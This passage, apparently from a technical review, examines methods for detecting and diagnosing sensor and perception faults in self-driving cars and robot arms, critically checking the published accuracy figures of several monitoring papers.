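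*e*ᵢ ← update(*e*ᵢ, aggregate of *e*ⱼ over all neighbours *j*)

The update and aggregate functions are learned in training. After several rounds, a final layer uses each failure mode's numbers to classify it as active or inactive. Such a network doesn't have to assume the Noisy-OR formula, so it could in principle learn that certain faults cancel each other out, but it would need training examples in which they do.

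### The Apollo experiment

Antonante and colleagues tested all these methods in 2022 on version 7 of Apollo. They drove a simulated car through ten scenes at different times of day and in rain and fog. The scenes included a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, the overturned truck from the crash in Taiwan, and two turkeys walking into the road. They ran the 18 tests every 0.3 seconds, which gave 1,650 graphs. They used 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for the final test.

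They compared the methods with two rules that need no training. When a test fails, the simpler rule marks every failure mode in the test's scope as active. The ranking rule marks only those of the less reliable module, using an order the designer fixes in advance, with radar at the top, then fusion, lidar and camera. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GraphSAGE was the best of the four graph neural networks at identification.

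| Method | Identification, all entries | Identification, outputs | Identification, modules | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 96.72 | 83.03 | 76.67 |
| GraphSAGE | 92.84 | 96.46 | 81.97 | 76.67 |
| Ranking rule | 92.39 | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 |
| Smallest set | 91.06 | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 |
| Simplest rule | 84.85 | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 |

According to the paper's table, the factor graph's overall accuracy was 93.30 per cent, less than one percentage point above the ranking rule's. For modules, the ranking rule did better than the factor graph. The paper's text gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72 per cent, but in the table that figure is for outputs only.

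Most entries in the state vector are zero most of the time, which makes all these accuracies look high. The factor graph had a precision of 85.22 per cent and a recall of 67.12 per cent. Together with its accuracy on outputs, these figures imply that 146 of the 1,980 output entries in the test set were nonzero. A program that never reported a fault would therefore have scored 92.6 per cent on outputs, more than the simplest rule did. The factor graph did much better than such a program, but it still missed 48 of the 146 errors and raised 17 false alarms.

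The comparison between the factor graph and the ranking rule may also favour the factor graph. Antonante and colleagues split the graphs at random and note that graphs from moments only 0.3 seconds apart may have ended up on different sides of the split. This kind of leakage, which inflated the results for motor bearings, can help the trained methods but not the fixed rules. The factor graph's lead of 0.91 points corresponds to 24 of 2,640 entries, so modest leakage could account for it.

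The ranking rule's good results depend on the order the designer chose. For the muddy, crooked car it gives the right answer, even when the fused list follows the lidar, because it never marks the radar as faulty in a comparison with another module. If the knock had turned the radar instead, the rule would mark the lidar and the fused list as faulty, and also the camera if its window were clean. The rule therefore does worst when the fault is in a module that engineers have always been able to trust, and a factor graph trained on data with few radar faults would have a similar bias.

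### Detection without identification

For fault detection, both fixed rules and the smallest-set method raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, so they have the same accuracy of 89.09 per cent (147 of the 165 graphs). The factor graph reached only 76.67 per cent. Antonante and colleagues explain that it may treat a failed test as a false alarm. They recommend a simple rule for detection and the factor graph for identification.

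However, the gap is smaller than it seems. The 76.67 per cent is the average of 88.48 per cent for detecting that any output is wrong and 64.85 per cent for detecting that any module is. For outputs, the factor graph was right in 146 graphs, one fewer than the simple rules. Its weakness was in the module entries, but these follow from the output entries, so a monitor could derive them from those and avoid much of the problem.

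Better inference can't make up for tests that miss too many failures. In a breakdown by scene, using pairs of consecutive moments, the tests' own recall ranged from 38 per cent with the turkeys to 76 per cent with the overturned truck. The factor graph's recall for outputs ranged from 34 per cent in a scene with traffic cones to 100 per cent when a car cut in from the left. Antonante and colleagues deliberately used simple tests and list better ones as future work. Later research has also examined where in the pipeline a fault began, for example through the causal analysis in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025).

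### A limit on expected mistakes

Diagnosability is of little use for tests that can fail at random, because any set of faults can then produce any result. Antonante and colleagues therefore derive a second kind of guarantee, which limits the average number of wrong entries. If a monitor averages *ĥ* wrong entries on *W* independent samples, then with probability of at least 1 − *δ* its true average *h* satisfies:

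*h* ≤ *ĥ* + *N* · √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*W*))

The factor graph made 177 mistakes on the 165 test graphs, so *ĥ* is about 1.07. With *N* = 16 and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is about 1.69, so the upper bound on the true average is about 2.8 wrong entries per graph. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take about 47,000 samples.

The formula holds for any monitor, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. But it assumes that samples are independent, and samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same scene are not, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

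The formula also assumes that future faults come from the same distribution as the samples, so it gives no guarantee for a novel fault. The ten scenes varied the traffic, light and weather, but none had a knocked lidar. *ĥ* would therefore be the same whether the factor graph handled a knocked lidar well or badly. More samples from these scenes would tighten the limit but provide no more information about that fault.

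Antonante and colleagues then convert the limit into a probability that a single diagnosis contains no more than a given number of mistakes. This doesn't follow, because you can infer little about a single diagnosis from an average. A monitor that makes no mistakes in nine diagnoses out of ten and gets ten entries wrong in the other averages one mistake per diagnosis. With enough samples, their formula would put the probability of at most two mistakes close to 100 per cent, but the true probability is 90 per cent.

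### Checks over time

A module can also contradict its own earlier output. A car that was 50 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago can't now be 30 metres ahead. This comparison works even when only one sensor detects the car. Antonante and colleagues build a temporal diagnostic graph by stacking the graphs of consecutive moments and adding tests between them. They prove that the stacked graph is at least as diagnosable as its least diagnosable moment. In the experiment, stacking two moments raised the factor graph's accuracy from 93.30 to 93.60 per cent but lowered the smallest-set method's accuracy from 91.06 to 89.26 per cent.

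In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) wrote such checks in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold from one frame to the next. If the camera detects an object with a confidence above 0.8 and the object isn't near the edge of the image, one rule requires the same object to appear in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Another rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent. A box 40 pixels wide that jumps 30 pixels to the side overlaps by 25 per cent and breaks this rule.

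Suppose the camera detects a cyclist, loses her for one frame and detects her again. The first rule raises an alarm only when she reappears. If mud hides her permanently, the rule has no new detection to check and raises no alarm. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck also breaks the rule, even though the camera is working correctly. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the checks take about half a millisecond per frame for ten objects, but not how many errors the checks catch or how many false alarms they raise.

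Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, did measure this for a monitor with two parts. One part divides the surroundings into square cells and marks those where the lidar hits something. An occupied cell that no reported object covers indicates a missed object, and a reported object with no occupied cells indicates a ghost. The other part checks whether each object moves in a physically possible way. For example, it raises an alarm if an object's reported speeds imply an acceleration above 7 m/s², or if the object isn't where its last position and speed predict.

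The researchers injected errors into a driving simulator's true list of objects and counted how many the monitor found. They aimed to detect position errors of about 1 metre, which can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and speed errors of about 3 m/s. The table shows the smallest errors that the monitor detected reliably.

| Injected error | Lidar cells | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
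| Lasting position error | 0.7 m | Not detectable |
| Brief position error | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Lasting speed error | Not detectable | 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | Not detectable | 2 m/s |

The lidar figures are for cells half a metre wide. With cells of 0.2 metres, the monitor could detect lasting errors of 0.4 metres. The monitor reliably detected only errors that made an object seem farther away than it was, which are the more dangerous ones. On real lidar recordings from nuScenes, recall levelled off at around 90 per cent, because other objects hid some of the targets from the lidar.

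The motion check is better at detecting brief errors because they create a jump. If a car's reported speed rises from 10 to 16 m/s within a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 60 m/s². If the reported speed is always 16 m/s, there is no acceleration, and the only clue is that the car ends up 0.6 metres short of its predicted position at each step. A constant position error leaves no clue. As the share of frames with an injected error rose, the motion check detected fewer of the position errors, because they lasted longer and began to look like constant errors.

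Neither part would detect the turned lidar. The occupied cells come from the lidar, so they agree with the object list if that comes from the lidar too. The sideways error shrinks from 2.6 to 0.9 metres as the car approaches the van from 150 to 50 metres. At 20 m/s this takes five seconds, so the van seems to drift sideways at about 0.35 m/s, far too slowly for the motion check to detect. Comparing the lidar with a second sensor remains the better way to detect the fault.

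### The "unknown failure mode" entry

The entry that Antonante and colleagues suggest for unlisted faults needs a test whose scope includes it. Without one, the smallest-set method always leaves the entry at 0, because setting it to 1 would make the set larger without explaining any test result. If the entry is in the scope of the same tests as camera misdetection, the two explain every result equally well, and the method cannot choose between them. The factor graph would distinguish them by the prior probability and the learned test probabilities, but there are no examples of an unknown fault to learn these from.

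The edges of the graph have the same problem. Antonante and colleagues advise designers who are unsure which tests are relevant to a failure mode to draw too many edges rather than too few, because training reduces the influence of the wrong ones. Training can't do this for a fault that has no examples.

However, many novel faults can be detected without the entry. Burned pixels are a new cause, but if they hide the van, the result is an ordinary misdetection, which the existing tests can detect. This gives cross-checks an advantage over a classifier that needs a signature for each cause, though the monitor still won't identify what a mechanic needs to repair.

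The entry matters for new kinds of output error. Apollo's 18 tests compare the number, position and class of obstacles at a single moment, so they all pass if the fusion module reports the van in the right place but moving at 15 m/s. The speed check that Buerkle and colleagues built would provide evidence of this error. But an engineer who adds that check has already thought of speed errors and can give them their own entry.

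## Monitors that predict harm to the task

A speed check catches speed errors whether or not they affect the drive. The fourth approach predicts whether the system is about to act wrongly, without relying on a list of possible errors. Its supporters argue that only wrong actions matter for safety, whatever the fault and however familiar the input.

A monitor that predicts harm should ignore a burned row of pixels that crosses only the sky in the camera image. A sensitive anomaly detector would flag the row, but the car can finish its drive safely. The monitor should raise an alarm about the turned lidar, because the car may steer into the broken-down van even though the point clouds look ordinary.

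Novelty is only a rough guide to harm, and the anomaly scores that Keser and colleagues tested were only somewhat related to perception errors. Harm also depends on what the car plans to do. A missed van matters less if the car is about to turn onto another road. The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues describe partly accounts for this by judging the car's action along with the scene.

Several monitors from 2026 predict harm to the task when a robot arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the carrot in the bowl", and outputs movements. It doesn't output a list of obstacles that a cross-check could compare with another list. A robot may reach for the wrong object because the network misread the image, or drop the right one because its grip was loose. Only the first is a perception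 failure, but the published scores count both together.

### From labelled runs to an alarm

Engineers usually build such a monitor in four steps:

1. They run the robot many times and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. At each step of a run, they record the camera images, the model's internal features or its recent actions.
3. They train a small network to turn the recordings so far into a failure score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1.
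4. They set the alarm threshold using successful runs kept out of training, often with conformal calibration over whole runs.

The labels cause a problem in the third step. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the whole run is labeled a failure, including the good grasp. SAFE, a 2025 monitor that much of this research uses as a baseline, applies that label to every step of the run.

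Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead train the network to find the bad moments. They pair each failed run with successful ones and penalise the network unless the highest score in the failed run is well above the highest score in the successful run:

loss = max(0, *m* − max *s*(failed) + max *s*(successful))

With a margin *m* of 1, a peak of 0.7 in a failed run and 0.4 in a successful run give a loss of 0.7, and only peaks of 1 and 0 give no loss. This loss lowers the scores of harmless moments in successful runs, such as an awkward pose from which the robot recovers. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

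The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of failed runs caught and the percentage of successful runs without an alarm. Random guessing gives 50%. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models. The SAFE figures are for its version without a memory of earlier steps.

| Robot and model | Known tasks, Hide-and-Seek | Known tasks, SAFE | Unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek | Unseen tasks, SAFE |
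|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 85.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| Simulated, π0 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 80.1 |
| Simulated, π0.5 | 85.6 | 78.8 | 71.3 | 64.1 |
| Real arm, moving cubes | 96.6 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 79.7 |
| Real arm, kitchen objects | 96.8 | 78.4 | 97.2 | 87.8 |

On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek outperformed SAFE in all five settings, by 6 to 12 points, although the two tests on the real arm had only 40 runs each. Methods based on distance from known features did worse when the task changed. With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis distance method's score fell from 67.0 to 51.3 per cent, close to chance. A new task makes the features unfamiliar even when the robot is doing it correctly.

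However, handling an unseen task is different from detecting an unseen fault. Park and colleagues added no disturbances in their tests on the real arm, so all the failures were the model's own mistakes, made with working cameras. They also warn that features taken from the action part of the model may not fully capture perceptual failures. If mud completely hides a van, a driving model's features may contain no trace of the van, and the planned action may look like safe driving on an empty road.

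### Judging the next action

A scene can look normal until the robot makes its next movement, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two risk scores. A detector computes the first from the current camera images. For the second, a predictor uses the features of those images and the model's proposed movements, usually the next ten steps, to estimate what the features will be afterwards, and the detector's last layer scores these predicted features. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

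Training sets the target to 0 throughout a successful run and raises it evenly from 0 to 1 during a failed one, so individual moments don't need labels. This treats the early part of a failed run as mostly harmless, but it also encourages the network to base its score on how much time has passed.

Liu and colleagues use a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms. On a failed run, a monitor scores 1 − *t*/*T* if it raises an alarm at step *t* of *T*, and 0 if it raises none. The final score is the average of two quantities, the monitor's mean score on failed runs and the share of successful runs on which it raises no alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets 0.5, as does one that always raises an alarm at the start.

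ReAP scored 0.701 with OpenVLA, while the best baseline, SAFE, scored 0.622. ReAP also beat every baseline in three other simulated settings, where it scored between 0.651 and 0.780. Much of the gain came from earlier alarms. FIPER, an older method, had higher plain balanced accuracy with OpenVLA (80.8 per cent against ReAP's 77.0), but its alarms came much later.

The proposed action contributes to these results. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained predictor actions from another run of the same task, its own score fell from 0.683 to 0.618. In one test with 75 failed OpenVLA runs, the predictor caught 17 failures that the detector missed, and missed 4 that the detector caught. Each threshold was set to allow false alarms in 15 per cent of successful runs, but the two together raised them in 21 of 75, or 28 per cent. With π0, they did so in only 3 of 90.

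On unseen tasks, ReAP scored 0.568 and the best baseline 0.556, both close to the 0.5 of a monitor that does nothing. Scores varied by about 0.06 between training runs, so the test doesn't show that ReAP is better. Liu and colleagues also set the thresholds using successful runs of the unseen tasks, which an engineer wouldn't have before the robot's first attempt.

The live test used a real two-armed robot. ReAP scored highest on the plate-stacking and cube-picking tasks, but SAFE scored higher than ReAP on cloth folding, 0.624 to 0.603. The system only recorded the alarms, so this test doesn't show whether acting on them would have prevented any failures.

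### Learning from success alone

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid failure labels altogether. They train a linear formula to read from the model's internal features how much of a task remains, using only successful runs. The target falls evenly from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The monitor compares this reading *r*ₜ with the share that should remain if the run takes the average time *T̄*:

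*s*ₜ = *r*ₜ − (1 − *t*/*T̄*)

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. A reading of 0.8 at that step gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

This method measures departure from normal progress, so it is closer to anomaly detection than to a classifier trained on failures. It can avoid flagging an unusual tablecloth that doesn't slow the robot down. But it may raise a false alarm when the robot takes longer to move carefully around a glass, and it may miss an error that doesn't delay the robot, such as putting the wrong cup in the right place.

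Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs with π0.5. It separated failed runs from successful ones almost as well as SAFE (AUROC 0.909 against 0.930), although SAFE had also trained on 300 failed runs. On unseen tasks, the two performed about equally well (0.900 and 0.896). The monitor was worse than SAFE at recognising which moments were already part of a failure (0.788 against 0.894), an ability that matters more for a monitor that has to act during the run.

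The paper reports that its probe, tested on a real arm, had an average AUROC of 0.78 over six tasks for individual moments, the best of all the methods. However, the six results in its table average only 0.72, compared with 0.76 for an anomaly detector called FAIL-Detect. The probe scored 0.26 at pouring coffee beans, much worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up so little of the image that the model's features may hardly change. On tasks kept out of training, the probe averaged 0.81 and FAIL-Detect 0.69, and the probe's score for coffee pouring rose to 0.84. With only 20 test runs per task, a change that large is a reason for caution about all the individual results.

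### An alarm in time to help

A correct alarm is useless if the system can't do anything about the failure. A car driving at 20 m/s towards the broken-down van needs about 43 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². An alarm at 60 metres can prevent the crash, but one at 40 metres can only make it less severe, unless the car can swerve.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulator and the model every few steps, then restored each saved state and ran it forward several times. In some repeats the model continued as before, while in others the robot first paused, put down anything it was holding and pulled back its arm. The experiment covered 1,562 original runs and 128,340 repeats. Some of the test scenes included noise in the camera images.

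In one setting, 66 runs failed. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of them included a moment when the model had at least a 50% chance of succeeding if it continued. The number rose to 34 when the model could also use the recovery movement. In the 14 runs, the last such moment came at a median of step 44 out of 220. A simple monitor that measured how long the gripper had been motionless raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average.

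Monitors that predict failure can be faster. Park and colleagues report that Hide-and-Seek raised its alarms an average of 2 to 8 per cent of the run's length before the failure began. The vision-language model GPT-5.2 marked the start of each failure, and human reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of its marks in a sample. But the average leaves out failures that the monitor missed, and the chance to recover may end before anything visibly goes wrong. In the simulated runs where the robot dropped an object, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the last good moment to continue came a median of 34 steps before the drop.

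### Whether acting on alarms pays

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to stop the robot and start again at every alarm. Stopping a doomed run early saves time, but stopping a good run wastes a reset and another attempt. The benefit outweighs the cost only if the false alarm rate is below:

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · *d* · *c* · (*T* − *t*) / *K*

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures the monitor catches, *c* the cost of one step, *T* − *t* the average number of steps saved, and *K* the cost of a false alarm. If a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful run of 97 steps, *c* is about 0.00103 resets. For the gripper monitor, *p* was 0.137, *d* was 0.879, an alarm saved 87 steps on average, and *K* was about 1.24 resets. The limit is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 / 1.24, or about 1 per cent. The monitor's actual false alarm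 rate was 7.25 per cent, so at these costs acting on its alarms cost more than ignoring them.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could tolerate false alarms in only about 3 per cent of successful runs. In a deliberately weakened setting, where 87 of 150 runs failed, the limit was only about 10 per cent. Park and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds that allow false-alarm rates of 15 to 25 per cent.

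Five standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation never showed them to be better than ignoring all alarms. One reason for the difference is that every failed run in the experiment reached the time limit, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. When the evaluation used only the early part of each run, the gripper monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

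Alarms helped in some settings with more failures. A monitor modelled on SAFE lowered the cost in three of six tests in the weakened settings. The robot's response to an alarm also matters. Using the recovery movement instead of a full reset cut the extra cost of the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't establish a benefit in the two main settings. Park and colleagues avoided stopping the robot by having it choose the movement with the lowest failure score from several candidates, which raised its success rate from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent.

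The 3 per cent limit does not carry over to cars, because it assumes that a failure only wastes time and requires a reset. Suppose one drive in 100,000 is heading for a crash, the monitor prevents half of these crashes, and a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The monitor would then be worth using if it caused needless stops in fewer than 5 per cent of drives. This limit depends heavily on how much worse a crash is assumed to be, and a needless stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash.

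### Few failures to learn from

The real robots in these studies failed often enough to provide training data. In Park and colleagues' tests, 120 of 320 runs on the real arm failed. A car that failed that often would not be allowed on the road, and nobody can stage hundreds of real crashes to train its monitor.

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of labels needed. They first train a network on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict how the camera's view will change after each movement. They then train it on a small set of runs labelled for the current stage of the task, failure and completion. With 52 labelled runs, the network identified the stage correctly 93.1 per cent of the time. Robometer, a model of about the same size that estimates a robot's progress, reached 88.8 per cent after training on the same labels.

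For failures, however, Robometer did better. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 59.4 per cent, compared with 45.9 for RoboMonitor, but its original training had already included many failed runs. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor reached 72.0. Networks trained on unlabelled recordings of mostly successful work therefore seem to learn to recognise normal stages more readily than failures.

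RoboMonitor controlled recovery in live tests. The complete system finished 35 of 40 real packing trials and 39 of 40 simulated sorting trials. No false recovery attempts were observed. These totals don't show how many trials would have succeeded without the monitor.

Simulators can provide examples of failures for cars, but only of faults that somebody has programmed. A monitor like the progress probe needs no such examples, but it could miss that a car is heading for an undetected van, because the car may still be on schedule.

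### Which component to distrust

A failure score of 0.9 may come from mud on the camera, a turned lidar or a loose gripper, but the cause may not matter for an emergency stop. A single score can even help when faults occur together, because the monitor is trained to predict their joint effect on the task. Mud and a turned lidar might each be harmless on a particular road but cause a crash together, and a monitor with suitable training data could learn this without identifying either fault.

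The cause matters more when the system has to choose between responses. The recovery movement made more failures recoverable in the main setting, but in the most weakened setting it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 of 87. Pulling back the arm and trying again may help after a loose grip, but not if the camera is dirty, because the mud will still be there on the next attempt. ReAP's two scores help distinguish a failure that is already visible from one that the next action would cause, but neither shows which sensor is faulty. A car could stop or slow down when the failure score is high and use cross-checks between its modules to decide what to repair.

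## Recognising combinations after training on single faults

A workshop repairing the car with the muddy camera and misaligned lidar needs to know about both faults, because cleaning the camera won't realign the lidar. The car may be the first in its fleet to have both faults together, even if its monitor has trained on many recordings of each. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* that separate yes-or-no detectors can find both, since each detects only its own fault. But Possenti and colleagues describe synergistic faults, whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

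Earlier results are consistent with both views. The train test pooled new combinations with familiar ones. On the hydraulic rig, the monitor recognised new mixtures of known conditions, but less reliably than it recognised recorded states.

### Signatures that add up

A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *x* be the features that the monitor computes, *x*₀ their values in a healthy car, and *s*_A and *s*_B the shifts that faults A and B cause. With *f*_A and *f*_B equal to 1 for an active fault and 0 otherwise:

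*x* = *x*₀ + *f*_A *s*_A + *f*_B *s*_B + *f*_A *f*_B *i*_AB

The last term, *i*_AB, is the interaction, meaning everything the two faults do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. In a recording of a single fault, *f*_A *f*_B is always zero, so such recordings contain no information about the interaction, however many there are.

If the interaction is zero, separate detectors can recognise combined faults. Suppose a healthy car has the features (0, 0), mud shifts them to (4, 0) and a turned lidar shifts them to (0, 4). Both faults together shift them to (4, 4). A mud detector that raises an alarm when the first feature is above 2 is right in all four cases, although it never trained on both faults together.

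Success isn't guaranteed even here. Another detector might raise an alarm when the first feature exceeds the second by more than 2. It is also right about the healthy, muddy and crooked cars, but at (4, 4) the difference is 0, so it misses the mud. Single-fault recordings can't show which rule is better. For a linear detector with a sigmoid output, the usual loss function even favours the worse rule, giving the second feature a negative weight because that feature is large only in training examples without mud. The mud score then drops when the lidar is also crooked, and whether it stays above the threshold depends on the details of the training.

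Engineers could leave the crooked cars out of the mud detector's training data. Training would then no longer push the detector to report "no mud" on crooked cars, but the detector would also no longer learn to tell mud from other faults that resemble it.

### Signatures that don't

Masking is the worst case. When mud hides the van from the camera, there is no position to compare, so the second feature defaults to 0. The muddy, crooked car then has the features (4, 0), the same as a car that is only muddy. No detector can use these features to distinguish the two, even after training on thousands of cars with both faults. It needs either a later obstacle that the mud doesn't cover or a comparison of the lidar with the radar.

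Saturation also destroys information. Suppose the average brightness of an image is normally 0.3 and can't exceed 1. Glare alone adds 0.6, giving 0.9, and a stuck exposure alone adds 0.7, giving 1.0. Together they would add up to 1.6, but the brightness stops at 1.0, the same value as for the stuck exposure alone.

When the effects of faults multiply, a better choice of features helps. Suppose fog leaves 40 per cent of the intensity of a lidar return and a worn laser leaves 50 per cent. Together they leave 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. The combined loss is therefore 80 per cent, not the 110 per cent given by adding the separate losses. Logarithms of the remaining fractions do add, since ln 0.4 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.2, so a detector that uses the logarithm of intensity doesn't have to account for an interaction between the faults.

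The lidar may still create an interaction between the faults. If it discards returns below 25 per cent of their normal intensity, the obstacle remains visible with either fault alone but disappears when both are present. A neural network can also introduce interactions. It computes its features in many non-linear steps, so the changes that two faults cause in those features may not add up even when their physical effects do.

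### Bearings damaged in two places

Vieira and colleagues tested separate detectors on ball bearings, but most of their paper is about whether such tests can be trusted. Two of them, Rosa and Silva, had already raised this concern about the Case Western recordings. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers on bearing diagnosis from 2025. Eight split their recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, such as the load, and one didn't explain its split. None reported keeping all recordings of a bearing in the same set, either training or test, and 17 of the 18 reported results above 97 per cent.

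Vieira and colleagues showed how this inflates results by simulating data for 48 bearings, with three weak features that indicate damage and one strong feature for each bearing that only identifies it. The best possible detector of damage would be right 90.3 per cent of the time. A simple linear classifier exceeded that limit on new samples from the training bearings, which it could do only by recognising individual bearings. A small decision tree did worse than the linear classifier on this leaky test, but better on new bearings once the training set had at least four bearings.

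For real recordings, they kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the test data. The table shows the macro AUROC, the average of the separate detectors' AUROCs, in per cent. The networks received the vibration as a frequency spectrum.

| Test data | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bearings absent from training | 90.21 | 61.25 | 64.34 |
| Includes training bearings under other conditions or with worse damage | 94.15 | 92.27 | 99.96 |
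| Final parts of the training recordings | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Because the networks are the same throughout each column, less varied training data can't explain the gaps. In the Case Western test, the new bearings also had damage of a different size, so that gap still combines the effects of both changes.

Vieira and colleagues tested combinations using recordings of 33 bearings from Hanoi University of Science and Technology. Five of the bearings are healthy, 14 have damage to only the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, and 14 have two of these types of damage at once. For each of 100 random splits, they put two bearings of each of the seven kinds into the training set and two others of each kind into the test set, then removed the combinations from the training set only. The detectors were random forests, which average many decision trees and did better on this dataset than a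 neural network.

| Training data | Training bearings | Bearings with each type of damage | Macro AUROC, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single faults and combinations | 14 | 6 | 80.50 ± 5.52 |
| Single faults only | 8 | 2 | 74.80 ± 6.20 |

The score of 74.80 includes healthy and singly damaged bearings, but it still implies a minimum for performance on combinations. For each type of damage, four of the six test bearings that have it also have a second type. If the detectors had ranked singly damaged bearings perfectly and combinations at random, the score would have been ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.5, or 0.67. To reach 0.748, they needed an average AUROC of at least 0.62 on the combinations, so they had learned something that carried over to bearings with two kinds of damage.

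Some of the fall of 5.7 points may come from having fewer training bearings rather than from the missing combinations. Removing the combinations also cut the number of training bearings with each type of damage from six to two, and Vieira and colleagues found on all four of their datasets that training on more bearings improved the results. A fairer comparison would have replaced each removed bearing with one that had only one type of damage.

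A multiclass model trained on the same single faults has no class for a combination, so at best it finds one of the two faults. Vieira and colleagues found that it did much worse than the separate detectors on inner-ring and ball damage. Even after they added a class for each combination, each with two training bearings, the separate detectors' recall for ball damage was still more than 20 per cent higher at the same false alarm rate.

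Naming a combination exactly is harder than these scores suggest, because all three detectors have to be right. For their comparison of complete answers, Vieira and colleagues chose thresholds with a false alarm rate of about 16.5 per cent. If each detector had a recall of 70 per cent and their errors were independent, they would name 41 per cent of two-fault combinations exactly (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.835). The detectors did best on combinations of inner-ring and ball damage, the two types on which they also most clearly outperformed the multiclass model.

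The experiment shows that separate detectors can recognise some combinations of faults they haven't trained on, but it doesn't show that they would do so for a camera. Vibrations from two damaged places in a bearing reach the same sensor and roughly add up, which is close to the additive model. Each type of damage causes vibration at its own frequency, which engineers can calculate from the bearing's dimensions and speed, and the random forests received the vibration strength at these frequencies as features. Mud on a camera has no such frequency, and it blocks the light that would reveal another fault. The bearings also had artificial damage and ran on one rig at about the same speed.

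### Correcting one output at a time

One can also look for several faults without using signatures. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2025) describes a program that replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one and runs the same scene again. If the failure disappears, the module, or something that feeds it, contributed to the failure.

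Testing every set of modules would take too long, so the program first reduces the number of branches. Where several branches meet in a fusion module, the program corrects the output of the shortest branch. If this fixes the fused result, the program keeps that branch and discards the others. Otherwise, it discards that branch and marks the fusion module as faulty.

It then searches the remaining chain of modules by halves. Suppose a chain has four modules, and the first and the last would each lose a cyclist:

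1. The program corrects the outputs of modules 1 and 2. The cyclist is still missing at the end, so there is a fault in the second half.
2. It also corrects module 3. The cyclist is still missing, so module 4 is faulty.
3. To examine the first half, it looks at the output of module 2, because module 4 would lose the cyclist anyway. Correcting module 1 brings her back there, so module 1 is faulty and module 2 only passed the error on.

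The third step deals with a form of masking. Correcting module 1 would not improve the final output, so a search based only on that output might rule out a fault in module 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. They altered the modules' outputs to create missing obstacles, ghost obstacles, wrong positions and wrong classes, either one fault at a time or in six pairs. The table shows the average percentage of faulty modules that each method found.

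| Method | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional root cause analysis | 97.50 | 89.83 |
| Adaptive interventional debugging | 91.33 | 47.67 |
| Driving violation cause analysis | 91.17 | 43.00 |
| Root cause discovery | 85.36 | 50.25 |

With two faults present, the older methods found about half of the faulty modules. Two of those methods stop too early or discard too much once they have found a cause. The share found by the new method fell by less than eight points, and its precision fell from 96.10 to 87.67 per cent.

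On seven groups of real faults reported by developers, its average F1 score was 95.39 per cent. All seven groups concerned missed obstacles. The scoring was also generous, because many of these failures had several correct explanations and matching any one of them counted. In one group, the system missed a cyclist beside a car because a neural network failed to detect her in the lidar data and a clustering module merged her with the car. Correcting either error would make her reappear, so an answer that named only the clustering module could receive full credit.

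When a correct answer had to include the faulty modules from every branch, F1 fell from 97.47 to 78.32 per cent for the version of Autoware that combines camera and lidar, and from 90.05 to 66.70 per cent for the version with two lidar branches. The lower figures are more relevant to a workshop that wants a complete list of faulty modules. If correcting the camera output were enough to put the broken-down van back in its lane, the program would name the camera and discard the branch with the crooked lidar.

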